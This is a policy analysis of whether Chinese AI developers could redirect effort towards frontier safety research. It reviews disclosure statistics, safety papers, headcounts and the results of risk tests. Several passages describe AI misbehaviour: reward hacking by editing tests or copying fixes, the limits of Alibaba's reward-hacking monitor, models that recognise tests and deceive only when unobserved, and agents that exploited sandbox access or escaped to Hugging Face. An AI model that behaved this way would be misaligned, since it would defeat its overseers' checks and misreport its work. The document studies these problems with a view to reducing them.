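# Moving Chinese AI researchers and laboratories towards safety research: prospects and obstacles

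## Chinese AI developers and what a move to safety research would mean

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, through malfunction, or because people can no longer correct or stop them. Companies in China train more of the world's strong general-purpose AI models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) than companies in any other country except the United States. They employ many capable researchers, but outside observers know of few who work on safety in this sense. Whether more of them could, and what would lead them to do so, depends first on who employs them and what "safety" means where they work.

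### Who builds the models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The Chinese companies get their money from quite different sources.

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei are the giants among Chinese AI developers. Each employs tens of thousands of people or more, most of whom do not work on AI models, and each can pay for its models out of another business, such as shopping, games, advertising, search or telecoms equipment. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, while Huawei and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are not.

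DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax are far smaller and do little besides AI. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and at the end of 2025 it had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. A data-mining group there released the first GLM model in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. In June 2026 Semafor reported that Z.ai would put the proceeds of a domestic share listing into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, in Shanghai, grew on venture capital.

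Some developers started in other industries. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Gul reports that Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

Most Chinese AI developers are short of money. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that works on AI risk, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. One reason is that most of the six release their best models as open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters without paying. The essay also estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much compute (the chips and chip time needed to train, run and study models) as China. A Chinese manager who assigns chips or people to safety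 research is therefore drawing on a small supply.

State-backed institutes have no comparable business to protect and get most of their money from the government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best known. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, set up in late 2018, does technical work and runs conferences that bring in foreign safety researchers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the scientist Yi Zeng, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which reports to the industry ministry, focus more on policy and standards.

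University groups are smaller still, typically a professor or two with students, funded by grants. 80,000 Hours' career guide *China-related AI safety and governance* highlights Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab, the Foundations of Machine Learning Lab at Tsinghua, a group at Fudan University, and Quanshi Zhang's laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which studies interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Members of such groups sometimes work with companies on safety.

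### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, meaning that Chinese models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did that much earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. These estimates are close to the longer record. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a low of four months and a high of 14.

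*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily on 9 October, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Inc. Russia attributes the same figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysts had measured about 15 per cent earlier in the year and 9 per cent in May. This figure and the estimate in months can both be right. On the LiveBench test in September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a difference of about 3 per cent, yet DeepSeek came sixth and only three Chinese models made the top fifteen. When strong models score close together near the top of a test, a couple of points can represent months of work. The estimate in months therefore seems the better guide to when a Chinese model will have a given ability.

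How close Chinese models are to American ones also depends on the skill being tested. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek survey, describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as practically level with Anthropic's most advanced model when Kimi K3 was released in July. That same month, the British and American government testing bodies published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall on the cyber tasks, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology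 gap with US*.

Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by following their work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it so closely. One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. The origin of an ability makes little difference to safety, though. If an American model can do something dangerous in spring, a Chinese model can probably do it by autumn, and that model may well be free to download.

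### Three jobs under one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and official usage extends it to political and social stability. For example, in an article published in September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI dangers that included threats to political and ideological security, deepfake rumours, cyberattacks and leaked data. So an *anquan* engineer at an AI company may spend the week fixing a flaw that could let outsiders read customers' records, which is useful but has almost nothing to do with whether the company's model would deceive its users.

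Content safety is narrower and means keeping a model from producing text or images that are illegal, politically forbidden or offensive. In China it is a legal condition of launching a model, which a company must first file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. According to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and official language, the standards for that filing took effect in November 2025 and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month, and safeguards against 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". A typical task is to write the month's new questions about Taiwan, put them to the model, and filter or retrain it where its answers break the rules.

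Researchers at China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with official initiatives. A content-safety team would probably count the Zhipu and DeepSeek replies as passes.

Frontier safety is work on the severe risks of the most capable models: help with weapons or cyberattacks, deception, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system. A researcher might put a model in a sealed test environment, give it a long job and the means to switch off the program that monitors it, and record how often it switches the monitor off. This work requires different knowledge from the Taiwan questions, though both involve provoking a model and noting its response.

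Official Chinese documents now include the frontier meaning of *anquan*. The government's AI governance framework 2.0, published in 2025, lists loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the threats. Observers disagree about how much to read into such language. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took as a sign that Chinese and Western developers think alike about catastrophic risk. China Media Project responds that ten of the 17 also had input into the regulator's content standards, and that the pledge should be read in that light. Both readings are possible because *anquan* covers both frontier safety and content control. The term doesn't indicate how much of each a company does, so one that reports a large "safety team" may have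 nobody working on frontier safety.

### What would count as redirection

Redirection here means a lasting shift of resources to frontier safety from other AI work, including content safety. It can take three forms: researchers change fields, some compute goes to frontier safety instead of other work, or an existing safety team changes the questions it studies.

A hypothetical company has 8,000 chips and 300 staff, of whom 150 train models, 30 work on content safety, and 120 work in products, sales and administration. Nobody works on frontier safety. Each row below starts from this position, and the figures are also invented.

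| Form | What the company does | Frontier-safety effort gained | "Safety staff" an outsider would count (30 before) | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Moves 6 model-training researchers to the study of deception | 6 full-time researchers | 36 | 4 per cent of its model-training staff |
| Compute | Reserves 400 chips for safety experiments, which the training teams run alongside their other work | 5 per cent of its chips | 30 | Speed: a 100-day training run on all its chips now takes about 105 days |
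| Questions | Has 10 of the 30 content-safety staff test for weapons help and evasion of monitoring | 10 full-time staff, who need retraining | 30 | A third of the team that keeps the regulator satisfied |

An outsider who counts safety staff would notice only the first change, which is not the largest. The forms also depend on one another. Six researchers without chips can do little beyond reading and small experiments, and 400 reserved chips will gradually return to product work if nobody has time to use them.

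Temporary assignments and changes of name do not count as redirection. If the six researchers test one model before its launch and return to their previous work two months later, the company has run a safety check but has not redirected its research. Renaming the content team "frontier safety" without changing its question bank does not redirect research either. Redirection is easier for a growing company, which can assign to frontier safety new posts that would otherwise have gone to model training, so nobody has to give up a project. DeepSeek hoped in mid-2026 to at least double the size of all its departments.

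### Why some people want this and others doubt it

AI safety is an unsolved problem that few people work on. 80,000 Hours has estimated that there are a few hundred full-time technical safety researchers in the world. That estimate is rough and probably old, but even if the true number is now several times higher, a few dozen more strong researchers would make a noticeable difference. China is an obvious place to look for them because more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and more of them now stay to work.

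People outside China also have a direct stake because they use the models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla count in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, according to El Financiero. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it must do any testing before release. A determined user can still train the safeguards out of a downloaded model, so the benefits would mainly be fewer accidents and better decisions about which models to release.

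Researchers who move to safety could also influence government. Most Chinese think tanks and university departments have some tie to it, and 80,000 Hours suggests that senior researchers can help draft policy. A professor who has seen a Chinese model deceive its testers in a Chinese laboratory would presumably be more persuasive to officials in Beijing than a paper from California.

Doubters object that safety research can also make models more capable. 80,000 Hours, which on balance favours safety careers at Chinese developers, warns that someone who takes such a job might "simply accelerate the technology" and make the race worse. Research on reward hacking, for example, can improve capabilities. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task as intended, such as by altering a program's tests instead of repairing the program. A method that stops this makes the model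 more trustworthy, but also a better programmer that the company can sell. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon does much less to improve the product. The objection is therefore stronger against some research questions than others, which seems a better reason to choose the questions carefully than to oppose moving researchers to safety altogether. Some in Washington go further and object on security grounds to almost any help for Chinese laboratories.

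The other worry is that safety research could strengthen state control. Training that makes a model reliably refuse to give instructions for a nerve agent will also make it refuse questions about Taiwan if someone adds them to the list of banned subjects. China Media Project points out that some researchers count empowering authoritarian governments to manipulate information among the catastrophic risks of AI, so better methods for steering models could reduce one such risk and increase another. Tests for deception or weapons knowledge are less useful for censorship than better refusal training is. The worry is most serious where a content-safety team moves to safety research by changing its test questions, because the same people still work for the same managers and still have to make monthly updates to the content-safety question bank.

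## How much safety work Chinese developers do now

Outsiders cannot see how a Chinese developer divides its staff and chips between content safety and frontier safety. They have to rely on research papers, published test results, counts of people at known organisations, and the behaviour of released models. None of these was designed to measure a shift towards safety research, and they give quite different impressions. A baseline is still useful, because without one it will be hard to tell a real increase in safety work from a more thorough count.

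### Research papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts Chinese safety papers. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found roughly 130, with nearly 15 a month in the last six months of that period, up from six a month in the seven months before. These figures are now out of date, and Concordia released a new edition on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The 2024 edition remains useful mainly because it explains how the researchers chose the papers, which affects the count considerably.

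To enter the dataset, a paper had to study large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia left out work on smaller models, however relevant to safety, so that it could be confident about the papers it kept. Concordia says this is partly why interpretability looks scarce in the count, since much interpretability research uses smaller models. If a Chinese group had found a reliable way to detect lying in a small model, its paper would not have been counted, even if the method later worked on large ones.

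In other respects the dataset is broad. It includes work on watermarking, deepfake detection and tests of whether models share particular values, one of which covers Chinese values such as harmony. Some of this work is closer to content safety than to the severe risks of the most capable models, so there were probably fewer than 15 papers a month on frontier safety in the narrower sense. Concordia did, however, observe evaluations moving from toxicity and bias towards weapons misuse and power-seeking.

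Concordia also identified 11 key research groups. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three names on three or more papers, since those positions usually go to the senior people who guided the work. The previous list, from October 2023, had 13 groups. Concordia then raised the threshold for inclusion, dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four. The number of groups fell while the number of papers more than doubled, so comparing totals between editions requires checking the rules each one used.

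Few of the 11 groups belong to Chinese developers, and most are in universities. The industrial ones include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. Elsewhere, *The State of AI Safety in China* mentions a paper that researchers at Tencent's WeChat AI wrote with Peking University. In early 2024, then, most Chinese safety papers came from professors and their students.

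Even a perfect count of safety papers would be a poor measure of effort. A professor with five students may publish ten papers in a year, while a developer's team of ten, probably with better access to a powerful model, spends the same year testing an unreleased model and publishes nothing. Growth in safety papers is also hard to interpret without knowing how much Chinese AI research grew overall. If both doubled over the same period, no effort would have shifted towards safety.

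Some safety work appears in papers about other subjects. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville went through Chinese laboratories' technical papers about their models and found accounts of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashing internal infrastructure. In June a team at Alibaba published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, and concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when training keeps pushing towards an imperfect goal. A search for safety papers could easily miss a paper about coding rewards.

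### Published test results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured how much Chinese developers disclose. According to The Indian Express, it reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

The researchers read model cards (documents released with a model to describe it), launch notes and technical reports. They looked for a specific result for a named model, such as how often it produced harmful output, leaked private data, followed prompts written to get round its safeguards, or showed a dangerous capability. They did not count general statements that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe.

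| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of the 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 per cent |
| A result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6 per cent |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9 per cent |
| The remainder | 13 | 1.5 per cent |

The first two rows add up to the 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, that SemiAnalysis counted as having a result. Neither The Indian Express nor Arab48, a news site that described the method in more detail, explains the remaining 13. These may be releases whose safety information was too vague to qualify. Even if all 13 had complete results, the share would be only 5.1 per cent.

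The number of releases in the denominator matters more. According to Arab48, the 857 releases comprised 741 models for products and 116 for research, and SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released it with seven smaller versions would score one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, while a company that released a single model after a brief toxicity test would score 100 per cent. For reasons like this, SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank companies by their percentages.

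The 3.6 per cent figure also covers a long period. A weak model from 2021 counts as much as a flagship from September 2026, although hardly anyone would have thought to test the older model for the ability to escape human control. A figure for flagship models released in the past year would be a better baseline.

Although the denominator makes disclosure look rarer than it is among important models, the definition of a result makes disclosure of frontier-safety tests look more common than it is. Toxicity scores and refusal rates both count, and a content-safety team can produce either in its ordinary work. The same review has a narrower and more informative finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. A developer may still have published tests in one of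 these areas.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Leading American developers have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, some of them detailed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites 12 pages of an Anthropic system card on biological tests, which include virology questions and an attempt to get round the screening of DNA orders. American companies also release many small models and updated versions, so they might score a low percentage by the same method. Some American developers have therefore published a kind of test that Chinese developers have not, but the 3.6 per cent figure doesn't measure how large the difference is.

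The review of nine commercial developers also leaves out the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that by October 2025 the laboratory had published results from frontier-risk tests and its own strategy for reducing risks.

### Tests that companies keep to themselves

SemiAnalysis noted that companies could have run tests privately. They almost certainly did for content safety, since the filing with the regulator requires it. Many of the 813 releases without a disclosure must have gone through at least content safety tests.

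Frontier safety work is harder to assess. According to Arab48, DeepSeek states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis excluded general statements of this kind, and this one doesn't specify which risks the company tests for. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't disclose the testing. That seems plausible, since such tests are cheap compared with training a model, but a single anonymous claim is weak evidence.

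Some testing also happens outside the companies' own releases. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited companies to register models for a round of safety and security assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates to follow. A developer could take part without mentioning it in its model card.

In a country where developers that test for dangerous capabilities usually publish something about it, a developer's silence is stronger evidence that it does not test. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 100 developers test. If only one in five of those 50 publishes anything, 90 developers are silent: the 50 that do not test and 40 that test in private. A silent developer then has a 44 per cent chance of running tests (40 out of 90). If nine in ten publish, only five test in private, and the chance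 falls to 9 per cent (5 out of 55).

Chinese developers do not seem to publish safety test results routinely. Colville reports that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai also took down a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and directed readers to state databases for future findings. The lack of published results is therefore only modest evidence that Chinese developers do not test for severe risks. It is somewhat better evidence that they do not run large research programmes on those risks, because a programme with dozens of people over several years would be difficult to keep out of papers, conference talks and job advertisements.

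Private tests are also less useful to everyone else. If DeepSeek found a good way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, researchers at Moonshot or Tsinghua could not use the method until DeepSeek described it. Outsiders judging whether safety research in China is growing can reasonably give more weight to published work, even though some private work exists.

### People

A September 2025 estimate put the number of people working full-time on AI safety worldwide at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. The equivalent estimate for 2022 was 400. The 2025 estimate gives a rough staff number for each organisation, so readers can work out the Chinese share.

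The count includes five Chinese organisations with about 45 people, or 4 per cent of the total. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with ten people, is the only Chinese entry on the technical side. The other four are the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence with 12, the China AI Safety and Development Association with ten, Concordia AI with eight, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with five. The count includes no Chinese developers. It also omits the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Fudan, although all three had groups among the 11 that Concordia had identified more than a year earlier.

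Most of this gap is probably an error in the count. Its compiler used an AI research tool to help find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method works best for organisations that describe their work in English as AI safety. It could easily miss a Tsinghua group that calls its field natural language processing and publishes safety papers as part of that work. If the ten groups on Concordia's list that the count missed had ten safety researchers each, the Chinese technical total would be 110 instead of ten. Ten per group is a guess, but the calculation shows how much the Chinese total depends on which groups are counted.

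The worldwide count also has problems. It lists Apart Research twice, with ten staff in one entry and 40 in the other. It includes 25 people at a Cambridge institute, though one of the institute's researchers thought about a quarter of them worked on the relevant topics. But it leaves out academics who do safety research but don't belong to a safety organisation, and its figure of 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI looks low. Overall, the total seems more likely to be too low than too high.

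The estimate is close to useless as a baseline for Chinese developers. It comes from a list compiled without looking inside the companies, so a zero does not mean that nobody there works on frontier safety. A proper count would require each developer to report its full-time equivalents on frontier safety, separately from content and security staff. Otherwise, a company could describe three engineers who each spend one day a week on tests for deception as a team of three, although they amount to 0.6 of a full-time researcher.

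### How the models behave

A fourth approach is to test the models themselves. Concordia runs a monitoring platform that tests models from Chinese and American developers for risks in four areas and gives each model a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes earlier findings from the platform, in which the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then declined.

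GPT and Claude were among the most capable models but had low scores, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as ability. The declines in score at DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba could mean that their safeguards improved.

Concordia's later findings are less encouraging. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of the platform had launched on 19 July, so some of the August rise may come from changes in the tests. The platform also covers developers in both countries, so its overall trends may not hold for Chinese developers alone.

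The May finding is the most relevant to redirection. Safeguards against misuse improved, as one would expect from companies that already employ people to make models refuse requests. Loss of control, which requires different research, was the area that did not improve. This is consistent with Chinese developers putting most of their safety effort into refusals, but it would also be consistent with their working hard on loss of control without making progress.

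All evidence from behaviour is ambiguous in this way. A model may behave badly because its developer put little effort into safety, or because the problem is difficult and the model is very capable. OpenAI had a safety team as early as 2016, under Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Yet in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test environment and into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, an incident that Colville discusses. Judged by that incident alone, OpenAI would appear to do no safety research.

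Good behaviour by a model does not necessarily mean that its developer does safety research, either. A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack is safe in that respect even if its developer never thought about the risk. We cannot infer how many safety researchers Moonshot employs, for instance, from Kimi K3's low score on the British and American governments' cyber tasks. Distillation can also produce good behaviour, since a model trained on the answers of an American model that declines to help with weapons may learn to decline too, even if its developer does no safety research.

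A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neo Research found in June 2026 that some Chinese models recognise tests. Suppose a model deceives its users in 20 per cent of long tasks, but recognises three-quarters of all tests and never deceives in those. Evaluators would measure a deception rate of 5 per cent, which is 20 per cent of the remaining quarter. A developer could lower that figure by making the model less deceptive. Training that made the model better at recognising tests would also lower it, but would leave users worse off.

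Outside tests also reflect the evaluator's work more than the developer's. When SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used its own staff time. One advantage of open release is that anyone can run such tests on an open-weight model without asking the company that made it. But more outside evaluations of Chinese models would not mean that Chinese developers had moved anyone to safety work.

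Models' behaviour is more useful for checking developers' claims. If a developer announced a large programme on deception and its next three models deceived testers as often as before, even on tests the models did not recognise, it would be reasonable to ask what the programme was doing. Without such a claim to check, test scores are better evidence of which risks need work than of how much work is under way.

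### Signs of a real shift

A company can rename a content-safety team in an afternoon. The following signs would be harder to produce without moving people or compute:

1. The developer publishes results on cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for a named flagship model, at or before launch. As of September 2026 no major Chinese developer had published tests that spanned all three. The results should say who ran the tests, since a company can also buy them from outside.

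2. The same employees keep publishing. Concordia's rule for research groups would work here with small changes: at least one researcher employed by the developer in China has a senior position on three or more frontier-safety papers over two years.

3. Researchers experiment on the company's strongest models and report how much compute they used. A team with its own chips can train a version of the flagship to hide an ability, for example, and see whether the company's tests find it.

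4. The content-safety work still has its own staff. The regulator will continue to want its updated question bank, so if a developer announces 20 frontier-safety researchers and its content team shrinks by 20, somebody is probably doing the old job under a new title. Job advertisements can help here, as an advertisement for someone to study how agents evade monitoring describes a different job from one for someone to review banned topics.

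5. Test results change what the company releases. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, and in October it reported curbs on Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks. Steps like these may cost a company users, which makes them more convincing than a statement of principles. They are weaker evidence about research, because a simple filter or a request from officials could lead to the same step.

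Signing a pledge does not show that a company is doing safety work. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks. In October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which also described compliance elsewhere as patchy. Keeping the promise would be a useful sign, although a few people could write an adequate frontier safety policy in a few weeks.

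The second and third signs deserve the most weight because they track people and compute directly. The first and fifth are easier for an outsider to check. All of them could be applied to ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in its newsletter in October 2026. Because *anquan* is such a broad term, the department's name doesn't show whether its staff will study deception, protect customer data or review videos. If the same researchers are publishing experiments on ByteDance's best models in late 2027, the company will have redirected some of its research. It will have expanded its content moderation instead if the department's main product is a longer list of things the models refuse to discuss.

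## What Chinese groups have contributed to safety research

Moving people or chips to frontier safety would achieve little if the people lacked the skills. Published research is the best evidence of those skills, and since mid-2025 Chinese groups have published enough to judge them. Much of this research tests existing models, but in some of it, including the most careful experiment, researchers try to change how a model behaves.

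### Testing for severe risks

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory finished testing 18 models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory wanted to know whether any model was dangerous enough that its maker should stop developing or offering it.

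To decide, it used two thresholds from a framework it had written with Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks an early warning, a concrete scenario in which a model could contribute to such an outcome. The researchers define these scenarios by asking where the model would run, who or what would pose the threat, and which ability would make the harm possible. A developer can release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should go no further until its developer has reduced the risk.

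| Risk | Where the 18 models fell |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| AI research outside human control | All green |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication (an agent copying itself to other machines) | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given |

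Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The laboratory also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports that the cyber tests included nine scenarios built on real software vulnerabilities and two built on firewalls, and that no model could complete an attack from start to finish. In biology, it reports that the best models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. That ability might help someone make a weapon, or it might help only people who already have a laboratory and years of training. The AI laboratory did not claim to know which, and said it would need a more detailed study of the threat to say more.

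The absence of red results gives only limited reassurance. The laboratory set the thresholds itself, and its tests show only what the models did for one group of testers. More persistent testers might have elicited riskier behaviour from the same models. Developers have also replaced all 18 models since then, though their age hardly matters for judging the researchers' skill. To test for self-replication or deception, researchers have to build an environment in which a model could do these things and then work out whether it did, which they cannot do by adapting a list of banned questions.

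The laboratory released a successor report, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. It includes harder cyber scenarios and a study of agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It also tests ways of reducing the risks, whereas the earlier report mostly measured them. However, the five areas it covers do not include biological and chemical weapons, the risks that the 2025 report had left most uncertain.

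Other Chinese groups do similar testing. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), led from Fudan University, evaluated Alibaba and ByteDance models alongside American ones. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of frontier-risk tests built at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Twenty of its 21 authors list the Beijing institute as an affiliation, although the worldwide headcount of September 2025 put the institute's staff at five. Many are probably students or have their main job elsewhere, but more people in Beijing have evidently worked on frontier risks than that count suggested.

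### Reducing reward hacking

Chinese developers have worked on ways to stop reward hacking, because this kind of misbehaviour arises from the way they now train their models. Tests can reveal misbehaviour without providing a way to stop it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as honest work, training encourages the shortcut too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often two older DeepSeek models built on the same base took such shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, which had learnt mostly from examples, did so 0.6 per cent of the time. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. The two also differed in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account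 for the whole gap, but models from OpenAI and Google showed the same tendency. DeepSeek contributed to this safety research by openly releasing both models and an account of their training, which let researchers make the comparison with some confidence.

Alibaba's Qwen team has published the most careful Chinese experiment on the problem. In *The Verification Horizon: No Silver Bullet for Coding Agent Rewards* (June 2026), the team asked how developers can reward a coding agent for doing what the user wanted when they can only measure something close to that. The main experiment used bugs from real software projects. An agent gets a description of the bug and a copy of the program, edits the program, and earns a reward if the edited version passes a set of tests. The tests check only the finished program, so an agent that finds and copies an existing fix earns the same reward as one that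 works out the repair.

The team began with the tasks themselves. An AI judge read each one and checked whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them, since some tests demanded things that the instructions had never mentioned. The team then added a monitor, which worked as follows:

1. The monitor records everything the agent does during an attempt, including the commands it runs and the files it opens.

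2. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns. If it finds a match, it reduces the agent's reward, even if the program passes its tests.

3. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of attempts and looks for new kinds of shortcut. Those that recur go on the list for the next stretch.

The team compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it, on three public collections of programming problems. It reported successes with and without a flagged shortcut separately, and the two add up to the total pass rate.

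| Problem set | All passes, no monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 40.2% | 61.1% | 60.5% |

A pass is clean if the monitor flagged nothing suspicious in the attempt. On average, the monitor lowered the total pass rate by about eight percentage points and raised the clean pass rate by 20. Anyone comparing only total pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, which cheated. On SWE-bench Verified, more than half of that model's passes involved a flagged shortcut. The gap between its total and clean pass rates also grew during training. Late in the run, the total pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell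 sharply.

The team used the same monitor to train the model and to mark the results, which is a weakness. If a shortcut was missing from the monitor's list, it would have gone unpunished in training, so the model could have learned it, and the table would count it as clean. The AI reviewer should catch some of these shortcuts, but it reads only a sample. The true gain is therefore probably smaller than 20 points. The team could check this easily by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen clean passes, or by using a second monitor that had no part in the training.

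The result also comes from one family of models on one kind of task, but the paper's experiments with web pages suggest the problem is more general. When an AI judge scored pages from their code and screenshots, the model learnt to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. This did not happen when the judge operated the page in a browser, as a visitor would. The Qwen team does not claim to have solved reward hacking, and expects that developers will have to keep rebuilding their scoring systems as models improve.

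DeepSeek has described its defences but given less evidence that they work. Its September technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), explains how the company prepares programming tasks. Several agents try each new task, and another inspects the task and the attempts for mistakes and for ways to pass without doing the work. A repair agent fixes any problems found, and the task goes back for another check. DeepSeek also re-examines tasks whenever it uses them in a new round of training.

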